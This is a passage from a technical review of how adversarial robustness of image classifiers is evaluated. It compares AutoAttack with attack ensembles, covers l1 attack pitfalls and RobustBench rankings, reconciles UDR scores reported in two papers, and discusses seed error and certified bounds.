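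Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 models in l1, 12 in l2 and 10 in l-infinity. The l-infinity differences were small, with both methods above 98% on an index where 100% means reaching the frontier. The largest difference was in l2, where AutoAttack scored 93.7% on one ImageNet model and the ensemble 98.4%. AutoAttack therefore still looks adequate for l-infinity, but it is not enough on its own to support a claim of l2 or l1 robustness. They had to interpolate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets per model, so the smallest differences may not mean much.

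The frontier is also only the best result from this pool, so the index can be 100% even if every attack in the pool misses a perturbation. These attacks all follow gradients, so they could make a model like defence B, on which Square Attack was the strongest, look more robust than it is. Running Square Attack as well would cover this gap.

On these curves, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places as the l2 budget varied. For example, the l2 curve for Maini and colleagues' network, which was trained on all three norms, crosses the curve for a network trained only on l-infinity attacks. Whether the mixture improved robustness to l2 attacks, compared with that network, therefore depends on the size of the attack.

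Scionis and colleagues also propose a single ranking of models by the area under each model's curve. For the two models above, the areas equal the average perturbation sizes, 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, so B ranks first. But B is the wrong choice if the real attacker has a budget of 0.5. When the threat is known, the full curve is more useful than the area.

### What an l1 attack can miss

Attacks under the l1 norm can easily miss the worst case, so testing with it needs extra care. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l1 budget fixed and capped the change to each pixel value. The cap only restricts the attacker, so a perfect attack could never do better with it. But on an ordinary ImageNet transformer, APGD's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 67.3% with a cap of 4/255, which means the uncapped search had missed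 successful perturbations. Another l1 attack, FMN, succeeded on 76.0% of the same images without a cap.

A simple remedy is to run several l1 attacks with different caps and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds, since every capped perturbation is still within the l1 budget. The attack must enforce the cap during the search, because clipping a finished perturbation instead gave success rates up to 88 points lower.

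In six of the experiment's 12 CIFAR settings, the l1 attacks kept at least 95% of their success when no pixel value could change by more than 8/255, a cap that keeps perturbations inside the usual l-infinity ball. A model might therefore do better under l1 attacks because it has become more robust to faint changes, while large changes to a few pixels still fool it. Comparing accuracy with and without the cap would help show whether this had happened. However, the experiment used standard networks and small l1 budgets, and Shirian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks varied more.

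### What a RobustBench ranking measures

According to Scionis and colleagues (2026), RobustBench still ranks models by AutoAttack at one budget per norm. On CIFAR-10 it uses the usual l-infinity and l2 budgets. On ImageNet, the standard AutoAttack budgets are 4/255 in l-infinity and 3.0 in l2. The benchmark does not cover sparse attacks, so a high rank is weak evidence of l1 robustness or of union accuracy over all three norms.

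*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) states that the leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy and its best known accuracy. If a stronger attack has lowered the best known accuracy, that is the figure to use.

A leaderboard position also can't isolate the effect of a training loss, because entries differ in network size and training data. For example, the best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's evaluation used additional training data and reached 59.5%, while Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD model reached 53.4%.

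### Switching off one measure at a time

Liu and colleagues' experiments test the soft attack boundary and the KL budget both separately (UDR and HR) and together (SR-WDRO). If the two changes acted independently, the gain from both would be the sum of the separate gains. The table gives the gains in AutoAttack accuracy over PGD training at the same training budget, all tested at 8/255:

| Training budget | Soft boundary only | KL budget only | Both | Both minus the sum |
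|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 10/255 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 12/255 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The combination did better than the sum at all three budgets, which is some evidence that the two measures complement each other. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over three seeds, the figures in the last column have standard errors of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The advantage may also depend on the checkpoint, because the KL budget lowered accuracy at the best checkpoint.

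Some methods allow a more gradual test. Birrell and Ebrahimi, for example, blended ARMOR's weights with equal weights. If accuracy changes steadily as the blend changes, the reweighting is a more convincing explanation than a lucky run at one setting.

### Seeds, test images and compute

With $k$ seeds per method and a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/k}$. Union accuracy varied by up to 0.8 points in Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiments. If $s$ is 0.8, three seeds give a standard error of 0.65 points, so a one-point gain could easily be noise. Six seeds reduce the standard error to 0.46 points.

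The test set also adds sampling error, about 1 point either way even with 10,000 images when accuracy is near 50%. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that only the new model withstands the attack on 300 of the 10,000 images, and only the old model does on 200. The gain is 1 point with a standard error of about 0.22 points, compared with 0.7 if the models were tested on separate sets of images. This requires saving the result for each image, which is also necessary for computing union accuracy.

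Equal compute matters most when comparing methods whose attacks take a lot of computation, such as BETA-AT. But even SR-WDRO's small overhead, over a 200-epoch run, equals about 25 more epochs of PGD training. Longer training would probably make the baseline's final checkpoint worse, so a fair baseline could use the extra time to run validation attacks for early stopping. Weight averaging takes almost no extra time and can improve robustness more than many new objectives do.

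### Why UDR has two different scores

UDR's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 5.6 points higher in Birrell and Ebrahimi's paper on ARMOR than in Liu and colleagues' paper on SR-WDRO. Liu and colleagues' three runs varied by only about 0.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two papers compare as follows:

| | ARMOR paper | SR-WDRO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
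| Training attack | 10 steps of 2/255, budget 8/255 | 10 steps of 2/255, budget 8/255 |
| UDR, clean | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| UDR, 200-step PGD | 52.9% | 44.6% |
| UDR, AutoAttack | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| PGD training, AutoAttack | 42.5% | 41.6% |

The architecture and the nominal attack are the same, so neither explains the difference. The checkpoint probably explains most of it. Liu and colleagues' figures seem to come from the final checkpoint, when UDR's accuracy under ten-step PGD had fallen from 53.2% to 46.6%. Birrell and Ebrahimi's 52.9% under 200-step PGD is close to what the best checkpoint would score. This explanation is an inference, because neither paper identifies the checkpoint used for its AutoAttack figure.

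A stronger training attack could also lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy, but the effect seems too small to explain the whole gap. When Liu and colleagues trained UDR at 10/255, its clean accuracy was 81.5%, almost the same as in the ARMOR paper, but its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was only 43.9%. Other differences in training may account for the rest. Birrell and Ebrahimi used the code released with UDR, while Liu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150.

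Across the two papers, ARMOR-UDR leads SR-WDRO by 4.5 points, but ARMOR's reweighting accounts for only 0.2 of them, because plain UDR in the ARMOR paper is already 4.3 points ahead of SR-WDRO. Within the SR-WDRO paper, the KL budget added 1.3 points.

The same mistake is possible within the ARMOR paper, where UDR leads PGD training by 5.9 points, compared with 1.2 in Liu and colleagues' tests. The ARMOR paper's PGD result comes from Bui and colleagues' paper, so much of the 5.9-point lead may come from the difference in training. Measuring what a method adds requires a baseline trained and stopped in the same way.

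### What attacks, certificates and loss bounds can show

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on a particular image. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the stated norm and budget changes the model's answer for that image. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound.

One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests has both an upper and a lower bound on its robust accuracy. At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and the verified lower bound was 93.32%. The true robust accuracy on the test set must lie between the two, so robustness is unresolved for only 64 of the 10,000 images. Most of the CIFAR-10 results above have no verified lower bound, so their true robust accuracy could be well below the measured value.

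If a new model keeps 60% accuracy under attack and an old one keeps 55%, the new model may be harder to attack without being more robust. If certificates cover 60% of test images for the new model, it is more robust on that test set, because the old model's robust accuracy cannot exceed 55%. This proof applies only to the certified norm and budget.

Liu and colleagues' robustness certificate bounds the average loss on new data but doesn't identify any individual image as robust. Dividing the bound by 0.693 gives a limit on the robust error rate. An objective value of 0.35 would therefore guarantee an error rate of at most about 50%, but a value above 0.693 would guarantee nothing because the limit would exceed 100%.

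Even where their conditions hold, comparing bounds of this kind can't establish that one method is more robust than another. A method with a bound of 0.6 may have a lower true loss than one with a bound of 0.4, because its bound may be looser. To support a claim that the mixture improved robustness, the new method's bound would have to fall below the loss that attacks actually cause in the old one.
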